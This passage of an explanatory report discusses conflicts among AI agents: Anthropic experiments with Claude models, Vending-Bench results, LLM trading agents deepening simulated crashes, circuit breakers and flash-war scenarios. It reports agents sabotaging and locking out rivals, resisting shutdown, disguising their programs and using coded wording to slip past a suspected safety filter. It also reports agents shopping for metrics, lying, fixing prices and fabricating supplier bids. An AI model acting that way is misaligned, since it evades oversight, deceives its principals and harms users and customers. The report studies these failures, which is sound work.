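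The contest was not entirely fair, because the Rust agent looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. Its reasoning included a warning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and gave up their original instructions. That is much better than a wrecked server, but two of the three users would have found that their agent had agreed to abandon its task. Agents that asked for a person instead left the decision with the people whose instructions conflicted.

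### How much the set-up explains

Anthropic made the tasks incompatible on purpose, so the experiment can show what agents do once their tasks collide, but not how often tasks collide in ordinary use. No one intervened, although many of the agents asked for a person to do so. A colleague who replied within ten minutes might have ended those runs early, while agents working overnight could wait much longer than four hours for a reply. At least one agent also had full administrative control of the shared machine, which few employees would get for a job like this. With narrower permissions, it would have had fewer ways to escalate.

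Every run used three copies of one Claude model. This may have made the fighting worse, since all three tended to misread the situation in the same way. It may also have made the fighting easier to stop, because if one copy came to see the others as colleagues with different orders, they were likely to reach the same view. These runs don't show how Mythos 5 would fare against another company's model with different habits, or against Opus 4.6, which might keep fighting while Mythos 5 cleaned up its own sabotage.

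Agents may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026), on the abilities and risks of Mythos 5, reports that this model is somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it may be in a test. Its behaviour did not change dramatically when researchers altered its internal activity to reduce this suspicion. But they did this in different scenarios from the ones that produced the truces, so the agents could still have made truces partly because they suspected a test.

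### Fights over shared resources

The system card also describes an unplanned conflict, which Anthropic found while monitoring its own use of Mythos 5 and calls a "turf war". The agents were solving maths problems, and a fault in the set-up sometimes started several of them in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests to an outside service. Many of the agents shut down others in their directory and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. They disguised their programs, launched decoys and left scripts running to remove duplicates.

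Some agents did not realise that other agents were stopping them. They wrongly concluded that a safety filter stopped them whenever their reasoning contained certain words, so they switched to a "disguised vocabulary". They were trying to evade oversight, which is arguably more worrying than a fight between programs.

The agents came into conflict over the files and limits they shared, and apparently not because of anything in the maths problems themselves. An office's agents could therefore fight even if the office is careful not to give them contradictory instructions.

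Anthropic observed only one such episode and rates the behaviour as very rare, at well under one in 10,000 of the model's monitored responses. The rate is low mostly because people seldom put several agents in the same directory by mistake. In the episode Anthropic observed, many of the agents sharing the directory took part.

This model later reached a truce in 98% of runs, but Anthropic mentions no truce among the maths agents. One likely reason is that some of them blamed a filter and did not know they had a rival to make peace with. The agents in the language experiment had four hours to find out who the others were and could leave them messages. Anthropic says behaviour seen in real use inspired that experiment, and it may well be referring to the maths incident.

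Agents can also obstruct one another without attacking. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly started background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

This is a feedback loop in which every agent's precaution makes the problem worse. The more crowded the system, the more an agent seems to gain by asking again, and its extra requests add to the crowding. All the agents would have done better by taking turns. Instead they obstructed one another, though none intended to or had any reason to harm another. This fits the definition of accidental conflict, even without the hostility of the turf wars.

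### Traders that sell into a fall

Trading agents can harm one another solely through their effect on the price. Wang and Saxena (2026) studied this in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* with models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google. They described 108 market situations to each model three times and asked it each time to buy, sell or hold. The situations differed in the recent price change, whether the account was already losing money, and whether there was an unsourced headline about regulators investigating the company. With no headline, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its position was already down 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

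They then simulated a market in a single stock priced at $100, with hundreds of agents that followed these measured habits. Each agent managed 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, about as long as a widely used academic trading agent takes. An outside seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes. The sale alone pushed the price down 9.2%, about as far as in 2010. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the price fell 17.3%.

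A short calculation from the model's numbers explains most of the difference. The other traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. The outside seller sells about 733 shares a second, so the price has to fall by 733/80, or $9.17, before the other traders buy them all. If 400 agents each sell 300 shares within 240 seconds, they add 500 shares a second, and the price has to fall by $15.42 instead. The table applies the same estimate to other cases, assuming that every agent sells while the outside seller is still active.

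| DeepSeek agents | Seconds between decisions | Total selling per second | Estimated fall | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 733 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 200 | 240 | 983 | 12.3% | 13.8% |
| 400 | 240 | 1,233 | 15.4% | 17.3% |
| 800 | 240 | 1,733 | 21.7% | 23.7% |
| 400 | 120 | 1,733 | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| 400 | 60 | 2,733 | 34.2% | 35.9% |

The estimate is up to three percentage points too low, probably because liquidity in the simulation dries up when the price moves fast. Without that effect, 400 agents deepened the crash to only 13.4%.

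The last row has the same number of agents as the third, with the same shares, but they decide four times as often, and the fall is twice as deep. Fresher information can help a loop settle, but here only the sellers sped up.

In the 2010-sized crash, much of the extra depth may come from many agents responding separately to the same outside event, because a fall of 9.2% would have prompted most DeepSeek agents to sell even if no other agent had sold. A gentler shock gives better evidence that agents reacted to each other. When the outside seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, the price fell 2.6% without agents and 6.7% with 400 DeepSeek agents. The price fell by at least 5% in 32% of runs with 200 agents and 94% of runs with 300. Early sales seem to have pushed the price down to a level at which more agents sold. This result is less certain, however, because it rests on nine answers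 for each market state. When Wang and Saxena redrew those answers at random, the share of 300-agent runs with a fall of at least 5% ranged from 40% to 100%, while the fall in the 2010-sized crash with 400 agents stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%.

The depth of the crash depends heavily on the choice of model. In the 2010-sized crash, 400 Gemini agents deepened the fall only to 10.8%, and Luna agents left it at 9.2%. A market with a mixture of the three models fell 12.8%, close to the 12.4% average of their separate results, so mixing seems to have helped mainly by replacing some of the DeepSeek agents with ones that deepened the fall less. Variety can also make a crash worse. When Wang and Saxena gave their agents five different investing styles, the fall with DeepSeek shrank to 14.1%, but the fall with Luna grew from 9.2% to 12.7% because one of the styles was to follow the market's direction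 and sell as prices fell.

A headline can crash the market without a feedback loop. After a fake report of an investigation reached the agents, the price fell by at least 5% in every run with 300 or more agents, whichever model they followed. All three models usually respond to such news by selling everything at once. To check this, Wang and Saxena had Luna make live decisions using prices its own agents had already moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same rate as with the recorded habits.

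Except in that check, the simulated agents had fixed habits, so they could not notice one another, work out why the price was falling and change course. Such abilities made the truces possible in Anthropic's experiment. The simulation is good evidence about what a given habit does among many agents, but much weaker evidence about whether a capable agent would keep that habit as its losses grew.

### What training changes

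Results from Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, suggest that an agent's conduct towards rivals depends heavily on its training. Each agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, with instructions to do whatever it takes to make money. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents compete. Anderson recounts that Claude models there lied, fixed prices with competitors, threatened rivals and withheld refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and training to stand up to hostile agents. Anderson writes that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

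Andon Labs, which ran the tests, gives a slightly less favourable account in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It reports that the new model showed none of its predecessors' deceptive or power-seeking behaviour but still joined price cartels, though less than they had. The model was also much worse at running the business than earlier Opus and Sonnet models, so a developer that wants agents to do well in commerce has a reason to bring back something like the old training.

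The improvement did not last in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls that model "a step back toward the earlier models". In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 finished its simulated year with a record average balance of $11,182 but fabricated bids from suppliers during the year. As the article notes, a simulation does not prove the model would do this in a live business.

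Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, so both experiments tested the same underlying model. In the language experiment, where its rivals looked like colleagues, the model made peace in almost every run. It slipped back towards bad conduct when its task was to out-earn its rivals. Its truces therefore probably don't reflect a general disposition to make peace, which makes the language experiment less reassuring.

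The evidence from Opus 4.8 is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled comparison, since a new model usually differs from the last in many ways. The proposed cause is still plausible, because an agent that has learned to expect hostility may be quicker to see it in an accidental clash. Anderson also suggests that pressure to resist exploitation may make agents more committed to whatever goal they have. Neither he nor Anthropic reports testing whether the training left out of Opus 4.8 makes turf wars worse.

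Training agents to cooperate has dangers too. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under another agent's direction helped make them defer to one another during the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents, each seeking its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public board. Both outcomes were worse for customers than a price war would have been.

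### Ability, speed and likeness

Anthropic suspects that agents settle conflicts when they consider how others think and foresee how they will react, and it blames the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on repeatedly failing to do this. Another of its tests is consistent with this. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among them, so they could choose well only if each agent spoke up and the others listened. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups using other models. When a single agent had all the facts, nearly every model was close to 100%, so the weaker models could evaluate the evidence but failed to obtain it from one another.

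Some newer models avoided collisions by working separately rather than cooperating. Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together for 12 hours. In the 80-agent groups, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and those on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few were completed, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only those on Sonnet 5 both shared files widely and completed most of their changes. Working in separate files is a sensible way to avoid conflicts, but it would not have helped with the backend that all three agents had to rewrite.

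The more capable models were also better at winning. Anthropic warns that a model that is good at carrying out plans can take forceful action sooner, as the Mythos models did when they locked out their rivals before making peace. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 takes reckless or destructive steps towards an assigned goal somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. In some cases, measurements of its internal activity indicate that it registers such a step as a transgression while taking it, so recognizing a transgression may not prevent it. A faster agent may win a fight before a person has time to stop it.

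Copies of one model also tend to make the same move at the same time. When 30 agents started on an early version of the game, 18 of them gave their separate working copies of the code the same name. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Although the agents could talk to each other, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. This counts against Hammond and colleagues' hope that copies of one model might hold back from attacking each other, because these agents chose alike but chose the worse option.

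Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. But more capable agents may vary less. Wang and Saxena cite a simulated market by Ross and co-authors in which language-model traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced shares together, and the more capable models acted more alike. If the same is true of agents that share a computer, a group of more capable agents could include fewer that interpret an accidental clash differently from the rest.

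## How well halts, limits and protocols stop a runaway exchange

Anthropic's agents often reached truces by themselves, but exchanges, marketplaces and the internet rely instead on rules that restrain programs regardless of their goals. The record of these rules largely supports Bariach and Law's emphasis on the conditions under which agents interact. But a rule works only if somebody can enforce it on every program in the loop, and a badly designed rule can speed up the process it is supposed to stop.

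A rule meant to stop a runaway exchange can halt it, weaken each reaction, slow the reactions or cap their number. Weakening the reactions is the most direct remedy because it lowers the loop gain. A halt does not change the gain unless something else changes during the pause, such as buyers returning to the market.

### Halts in the stock market

On 6 May 2010, US stock exchanges had a rule for halting all trading after a steep fall in the Dow Jones index. The Dow fell 9.2%, short of the first threshold of 10%, according to *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020), by the stock exchange IEX. The pause that did take effect began in futures and lasted five seconds. The exchanges later lowered the thresholds and switched to the S&P 500 index. Since 2013, a 7% fall from the previous day's close has stopped trading on every US stock exchange for 15 minutes. A 13% fall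 stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

Individual shares now have price bands too. A large company's share price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes and restarts with an auction. Moise (2023) explains that the 15 seconds allow for a momentary lack of buyers or sellers, and the longer pause for a real change in the share's value.

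The market-wide rule had its first test at the new thresholds in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic triggered it four times in ten days. On 16 March the index fell 7% within a second of the opening and ended the day down 12%, but it did not reach the 13% threshold on any of the four days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and several large trading firms, concludes that the halts seem to have calmed the market without doing harm. The WFE, the exchanges' trade body, also says the halts relieved the pressure. Both groups have an interest in defending rules that exchanges run.

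*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results but concludes that the halts helped overall. Prices swung more just after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but the halts also brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen most. Nobody can know how prices would have moved on those days without the halts, and the falls had an obvious outside cause. A pause should help more when prices are falling mainly because programs are reacting to one another, since it interrupts those reactions.

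Safeguards can also trigger one another. On 24 August 2015, safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of many shares. Exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, kept trading without reliable prices for what they held. Their prices dropped sharply and led to 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. About 60% of the price-band halts that day came while prices were rising from their lows, according to FactSet, so the bands also delayed the recovery. The safeguards were only part of the cause. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* attributes the funds' halts to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of liquidity.

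Evidence from London is more favourable. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that a halt may not improve trading in the halted share, but helps keep trouble from spreading to other shares in a falling market. A halt probably protects other shares best when traders don't need the halted share's price to value them.

Price bands can miss a crash that builds over several minutes. Suppose a $100 share falls by $2 a minute. After four minutes it is at $92, but its five-minute average has dropped to $96.80 and the lower edge of the band, 5% below that average, has dropped to $91.96, so trading continues. If the share had fallen that far in a second, the band would have stopped it at $95. Wang and Saxena found this weakness in their simulated market. After a fake headline, 200 or 400 agents sold over about four minutes, and the bands caused no pauses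 in 300 runs. In their 2010-sized crash with 400 DeepSeek agents, the bands caused pauses, and the fall shrank from 17.3% to 12.9%. Without any agents, the fall was 9.2%.

### How an approaching halt can hasten selling

China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its share prices. A 5% fall in the main index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. On 4 January, the rule's first trading day, the index fell 5%, then reached the 7% threshold seven minutes after trading resumed. Both halts took effect again on 7 January, closing the market 30 minutes after it opened, and the regulator suspended the rule that day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

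Traders have long suspected a "magnet effect", in which the price is drawn towards the threshold that halts trading. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows how this can happen even in a market with no other flaws. In its model, two investors disagree about what shares are worth, and the more optimistic one borrows to buy extra. Once trading stops, the optimist cannot sell shares to limit losses and may be unable to repay the loan. The optimist therefore sells before the halt, and the price has to fall until the pessimist is willing to buy.

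A small example shows how selling ahead of a possible halt can feed on itself. Five investors each expect to gain 50 cents a share by holding for another hour, but being unable to sell during a halt would cost them $10, $5, $3.33, $2.50 and $2 a share, respectively. The first should sell once the chance of a halt exceeds 5%, because 5% of $10 is 50 cents. The others should sell once it exceeds 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%.

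Suppose each sale pushes the price towards the threshold and raises the chance of a halt by six percentage points. At a 4% chance, nobody sells. If bad news raises the chance to 6%, the first investor sells, which raises it to 12%. The second then sells, which raises it to 18%, and so on until all five have sold and the chance is 36%. Without the halt rule, none of them would have had a reason to sell. If each sale added only four points, the first would raise the chance to 10%, which is too low to make the second investor sell.

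The distance between the first halt and the next threshold probably matters as well. In China it was two percentage points. On 27 October 1997, under an older US rule, trading halted after a 4.5% fall, about 2.6 points short of the threshold that would close the market for the day, and prices fell that far within 24 minutes of reopening. In March 2020 the distance was six points, and the market never fell that far after a halt. These cases fit the explanation, but they cover only seven days, with very different news.

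Better evidence comes from trading in E-Mini futures between 2013 and 2020. As the market approached a threshold, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased, according to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) take this as support for their model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, the published version of the 2017 draft. But a market that has already fallen 5% is usually turbulent anyway, which weakens this evidence.

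Halts still help in the model by making very large daily price moves rarer, although they make medium-sized ones more common. Hui Chen told Vereckey that volatile markets need wider thresholds and that regulators should look for signs of disorder, not just a low price. He saw no obvious disorder as the US market neared its threshold in March 2020 and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents another model, in which a halt that depends on volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one that depends on how far prices have fallen.

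The magnet effect, in which traders sell early to avoid a halt, is a reason to doubt that foresight will prevent runaways. An agent that could work out what a halt would cost its owner might well sell early, while a crude program that sells only in response to past prices would not.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Halting trading on an exchange because of one firm's faulty program also stops other firms from trading. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring US brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

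Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of US share trading, lost over $460 million in 2012 when its order program malfunctioned without working controls to stop it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician updating the program missed one of the firm's eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, customers' orders activated old code on that server. The code had once stopped after buying or selling the right number of shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the share counter to another part of the program and had not retested the old code. In 45 minutes, the program turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

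Knight's staff had several chances to stop the faulty trading program. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to the program that sent the orders. The main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching it had to know them already. While the program kept trading, technicians tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too.

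Knight's case is useful evidence on whether people can respond in time, although its program was not reacting to other agents and so was not in a feedback loop with them. Forty-five minutes was probably long enough to disconnect the servers, but staff had no clear guidance on when to do that. Having people who can shut a system down is much less useful if nobody has decided beforehand when they should do it.

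### Limits on prices, orders and losses

A maximum price would have stopped the fly book's climb because one program would no longer have reacted to the other above that price. A limit on order size can weaken a reaction without removing it. If each contract the fund's program sold in 2010 led to ten trades, aiming for 4.5% of trading volume instead of 9% would have cut the loop gain from 0.9 to 0.45. Volume would then have levelled off at 1.8 times its starting level instead of ten times.

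Wang and Saxena tested two limits that work outside the language model, so an agent cannot override them. One stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. With 400 DeepSeek agents, this limit kept the 2010-sized crash from going deeper than it would have without the agents. It worked less well against the fake headline because the agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6% of those runs still crashed.

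The other is a ten-minute freeze on an agent's new orders after an unusually sharp fall within a minute, which in the calm simulated market means a fall of well under 1%. The freeze cut the average fall after the fake headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%, and in the price shocks it removed the agents' effect entirely. It also produced false alarms, freezing the DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and the Gemini agents 2.4 times in an hour with no shock.

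How an agent responds to reaching a limit can matter more than where the limit is set. Many investors use a stop-loss, which sells automatically once they have lost a certain amount. When the simulated agents sold at a 3% loss instead of stopping, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their own limits, so a precaution that is sensible for one investor can cause a runaway when hundreds take it.

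The good results also assume that every agent has the same controls. In the simulation, 200 DeepSeek agents without controls crashed the market in 92% of runs after the headline. If only half of 400 owners installed the freeze, the other 200 agents could probably crash the market on their own.

Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for AI trading agents and found that none describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. None of the seven with public code enforces a loss limit outside the model. These are research prototypes that cannot place real orders by themselves, so a broker's controls may provide some of the missing safeguards.

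### Waiting longer, and trading in batches

In October 1986 the internet link between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Computers that received no confirmation of a message sent it again, and the repeats added to the congestion that had delayed the confirmations. The engineer Van Jacobson and others responded by making computers cut their sending rate when messages went missing and double their waiting time after each further failure, a rule known as exponential back-off. Failures then led computers to send less, which reduced the congestion.

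The same rule would have helped the agents in Anthropic's job queue, whose background programs requested a place 30 times a second, or 108,000 times an hour. A program that waited one second after its first refusal and doubled the wait each time would have made 12 requests in the first hour.

Back-off works on the internet largely because operating systems have it built in, and few users have a reason to remove it. AI agents with competing tasks do have a reason to remove it, since an agent that keeps asking while the others wait will get most of the places. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that an organisation whose agents hold back from a shared resource will quickly lose out to others. They cite simulations in which language models used up a fish stock or pasture in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available.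 They want the platform to enforce quotas, prices or rationing. A numbered queue would also work, because asking again would gain an agent nothing.

In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders into batches and match each batch at a single price, for example every tenth of a second. Being a thousandth of a second faster than a rival would then be worth little, and programs could not react to one another several times within a batch. It is much less certain that batching would prevent a runaway. In Theocharis's model, firms settled when they took turns but could swing out of control when they all moved at once, as traders do in a batch.

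Spreading actions out over time should therefore help, and in Wang and Saxena's simulation it did, though much less with more agents. When all 400 agents made decisions every four minutes, they crashed the market after the fake headline in every run. When each agent had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, they crashed it in 13% of runs. With 600 agents and the same range of intervals, the market crashed in 97% of runs.

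Reid and colleagues also propose a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, which they expect to damp feedback loops. The delay would give people more time, but it could make the loop less stable because the agents would be trading on older information. A delay is safer if the agent can revise its order in the meantime.

### Stopping after a set number of steps

Internet routers use a counter to discard messages that have travelled too far. The counter often starts at 64 and drops by one at each router. Similarly, each mail server adds a line to an email, and a server rejects the email if it finds too many of these lines. The limit is normally at least 100. Both safeguards work without detecting a loop or interpreting the message's purpose.

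A limit on the number of steps works well when each message leads to at most one more. If each message triggers two, a limit of ten steps still allows 2,046 further messages, and a limit of 64 allows more than 10¹⁹. An exchange that can branch also needs a limit on the total number of messages. Agents that start other agents can branch in this way. Reid and colleagues recommend capping how many can run at once and how many requests they can make, and shutting each one down after a set time.

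The count also has to carry over from each message to its reply, and it doesn't when servers answer each other's errors. Two AI agents with different owners would have the same problem unless both kept the count honestly or a platform kept it for them. A simple count also cuts off long exchanges whether or not they are useful. A limit of 50 replies would have ended Ash and Flux's nine-day conversation early, but it would also have stopped their work on a coordination protocol.

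### Agents with different owners

A stock exchange can stop every trade on its own system, but many AI agents will interact where nobody has that power. In an August 2026 framework written for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues consider who could act in each setting. A company that runs all the agents can shut them down, including any its agents have started. If several companies share a platform, its operator can limit or pause their agents under rules the companies have accepted. On the open internet, no operator can halt a chain of reactions that runs across several platforms. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought the operators together to arrange such a halt, and that it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator who triggered one.

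US stock exchanges do halt trading together, but they have common rules and a common regulator, and they test the system four times a year. The table compares the main proposals for AI agents with the closest equivalent already in use.

| Safeguard | Nearest thing in use | Status for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Order freeze and loss limit outside the model | Brokers' order limits | Simulated by Wang and Saxena, with good results |
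| Pause when a price moves too fast | US price bands | Simulated by Wang and Saxena, with poor results |
| Pause across one platform | Halts on a single exchange | Proposed by Reid and colleagues |
| Pause across many platforms | US market-wide halts | Proposed, with nobody yet to run it |
| Cooling-off period before a deal is final | Cancellation rights for some purchases | Proposed by Reid and colleagues |
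| Shared log of agents' actions | Exchanges' trading records | Proposed by Reid and colleagues |

Reid and colleagues suggest keeping pause thresholds secret for shared resources, such as a pool of paid requests, so that agents cannot game them. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect, since agents could not tell how close a halt was. But agents could learn the thresholds from earlier pauses, and an agent unsure when a halt would come might take what it could even sooner.

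The proposed log would record what each agent did and link the agent to an accountable owner. Each organisation would sign its own entries so that nobody could alter them. This would help investigators, but a signature does not prove that an entry is true. A log of past actions also does not stop two agents from starting the same job.

Agents need a record of who is working on what. Ordinary software often uses a lock, which marks a file as in use so that other programs wait. A lock on each directory would probably have prevented the turf war among Anthropic's maths agents, which were not supposed to share a directory. The lock should expire after a while, so that a crashed agent does not block the others forever. In the language experiment, the agents could have learned from a shared record at the start that their colleagues had conflicting instructions, which many of them had to discover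 before they made peace. The record could not have settled which language the users should get.

### Whether people can respond in time

A person needs to make that decision, and many of the agents asked for one. Some of these fights went on for hours, so somebody had time to answer. The worst of the futures crash in 2010 took 14 seconds, so only an automatic rule could have interrupted it. Most work by language-model agents is currently closer in speed to the slower fights, though an agent can write a script that acts much faster than the agent itself.

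The number of requests may be a bigger problem than the speed of each dispute. If 100 agents each ask for human review once an hour, and each request takes five minutes, they create 500 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep more than eight people busy. Reid and colleagues warn that tired reviewers start to approve requests by reflex. They recommend a maximum load for each reviewer, above which the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people. They also suggest adding known errors to the requests to see whether reviewers catch them.

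A person also needs the power to stop an agent, because telling it that it is wrong may not be enough. Reid and colleagues describe an online project in which four agents spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had invented, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person stopped it.

When an exchange is too fast for people to intervene, they can still set the thresholds beforehand and decide when to restart. Restarting takes judgement, and delay can do harm, as it did in 2010 while trading firms' staff decided whether to switch their systems back on.

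## Whether machines reacting to machines could start a war

If two hostile armed forces both used weapons that responded to each other within seconds, a small clash could grow before any officer understood it. People who fear this call it a *flash war*, after the stock market's Flash Crash. Stock exchanges can halt every trading program at once, but nobody can halt both sides' weapons. No flash war is known to have happened, so the case for taking the danger seriously relies on comparisons, war games and earlier wars.

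### The argument from speed

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human action. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on such weapons, is probably the best-known advocate of the comparison with markets. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (*Foreign Policy*, 2018), he points out that regulators have managed the risk of flash crashes with circuit breakers, which battlefields lack.

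Scharre expects competition to push armies to act faster even if they distrust their own machines. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he recalled Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking what the United States should do if its rivals' machines make bad decisions but make them faster. Scharre does not think a flash war is close. He expects it will be several decades before swarms of drones fight each other along a whole front, and says that people still steer most of the drones in Ukraine.

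Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe how a flash war might begin. In a severe crisis, two countries station swarms of armed drones close to each other. Each swarm's software monitors the other swarm for signs of attack and has a fraction of a second to react. Waiting for certainty could mean losing the swarm, so its designers have a reason to program it to strike back at once. Altmann and Sauer cite the fly book's runaway price and the Flash Crash as evidence that programs already escalate this way. They add that neither country can test its software against the other's beforehand. The two booksellers could not test their pricing rules against each other's either.

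Altmann and Sauer do not expect this kind of escalation unless both sides have autonomous weapons.

### From a glint of sunlight to a battle

Suppose two navies each keep 200 drones near a disputed strait, and each drone carries one missile. A drone's sensor mistakes sunlight on the water for a rocket flame, and the drone fires. The other side's software detects the real missile and fires two back. The first side's software answers each of those with two more, and the exchange continues with a new volley every five seconds. By the eighth volley the two sides have fired 255 missiles, and by the tenth, within 50 seconds, they have fired all 400. The admirals learn of the battle after it is over. The first side's software logged a launch that never took place, so its records wrongly show that the enemy fired first.

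According to Altmann and Sauer, US and Soviet systems repeatedly raised similar false alarms of nuclear attack, once because of sunlight reflected off clouds and once because somebody had loaded a training tape by accident. In September 1983 a Soviet system showed five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction, although he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

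Petrov had time to judge the alarm because long-range missiles take up to half an hour to arrive. Drones stationed next to each other would leave only seconds to decide. Scharre doubts that an automated system would have questioned the alarm as Petrov did. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that a modern language model, unlike a program with fixed rules, might know what was at stake and ask why anyone would launch only five missiles. Her point is fair for decisions that take minutes, but a drone with half a second to react would probably have to use a much simpler system.

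Since at least the 1980s, warships and air-defence batteries have had automatic modes that shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a person, though crews have seldom used them in combat. In 2003, US Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre (2018) warns that one such failure can repeat across every copy of a system.

There is no publicly known case of two sides' autonomous weapons repeatedly firing in response to each other. It is also an assumption that such exchanges would grow. In the strait example, they grow because each side answers one missile with two. If each side answered with one, the exchange would continue at a steady rate, and if each also ignored half the missiles it saw, the exchange would soon die out. Markets show that programs can reach a loop gain above 1, but they are not evidence of what gain two navies would choose.

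Some versions of the argument don't require autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three US officers, wrote a fictional history in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* also mentions the worry that defence planners will rely on brittle AI recommendations that they cannot inspect. In these versions, people make the final decision but base it on machine output.

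### RAND's war game

The best-known attempt to play out such a crisis is a war game by the US research institute RAND, which Yuna Wong and her colleagues describe in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, as Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China is the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all four have AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions.

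In the game, machines reacting to machines did start a war. According to RAND's summary, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". Her team had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anybody caring, but the fighting went on until people died, and the game changed after the first deaths.

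The players also switched their systems to different autonomous settings to show how determined they were. As in the game of chicken, giving up control makes a threat more believable, but it also makes an accident harder to stop. If real commanders did the same, they would give machines the most control in a crisis, when a mistake would do the most harm.

One game cannot show how likely such escalation is. The autonomous systems were imaginary, so their behaviour depended on how the designers and players thought such systems would behave. The players also knew that nobody would really die, and the game was built around machine-speed escalation, so it was likely to produce some. RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. The result is best read as a plausible story that a group of people acted out.

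### Language models as rival leaders

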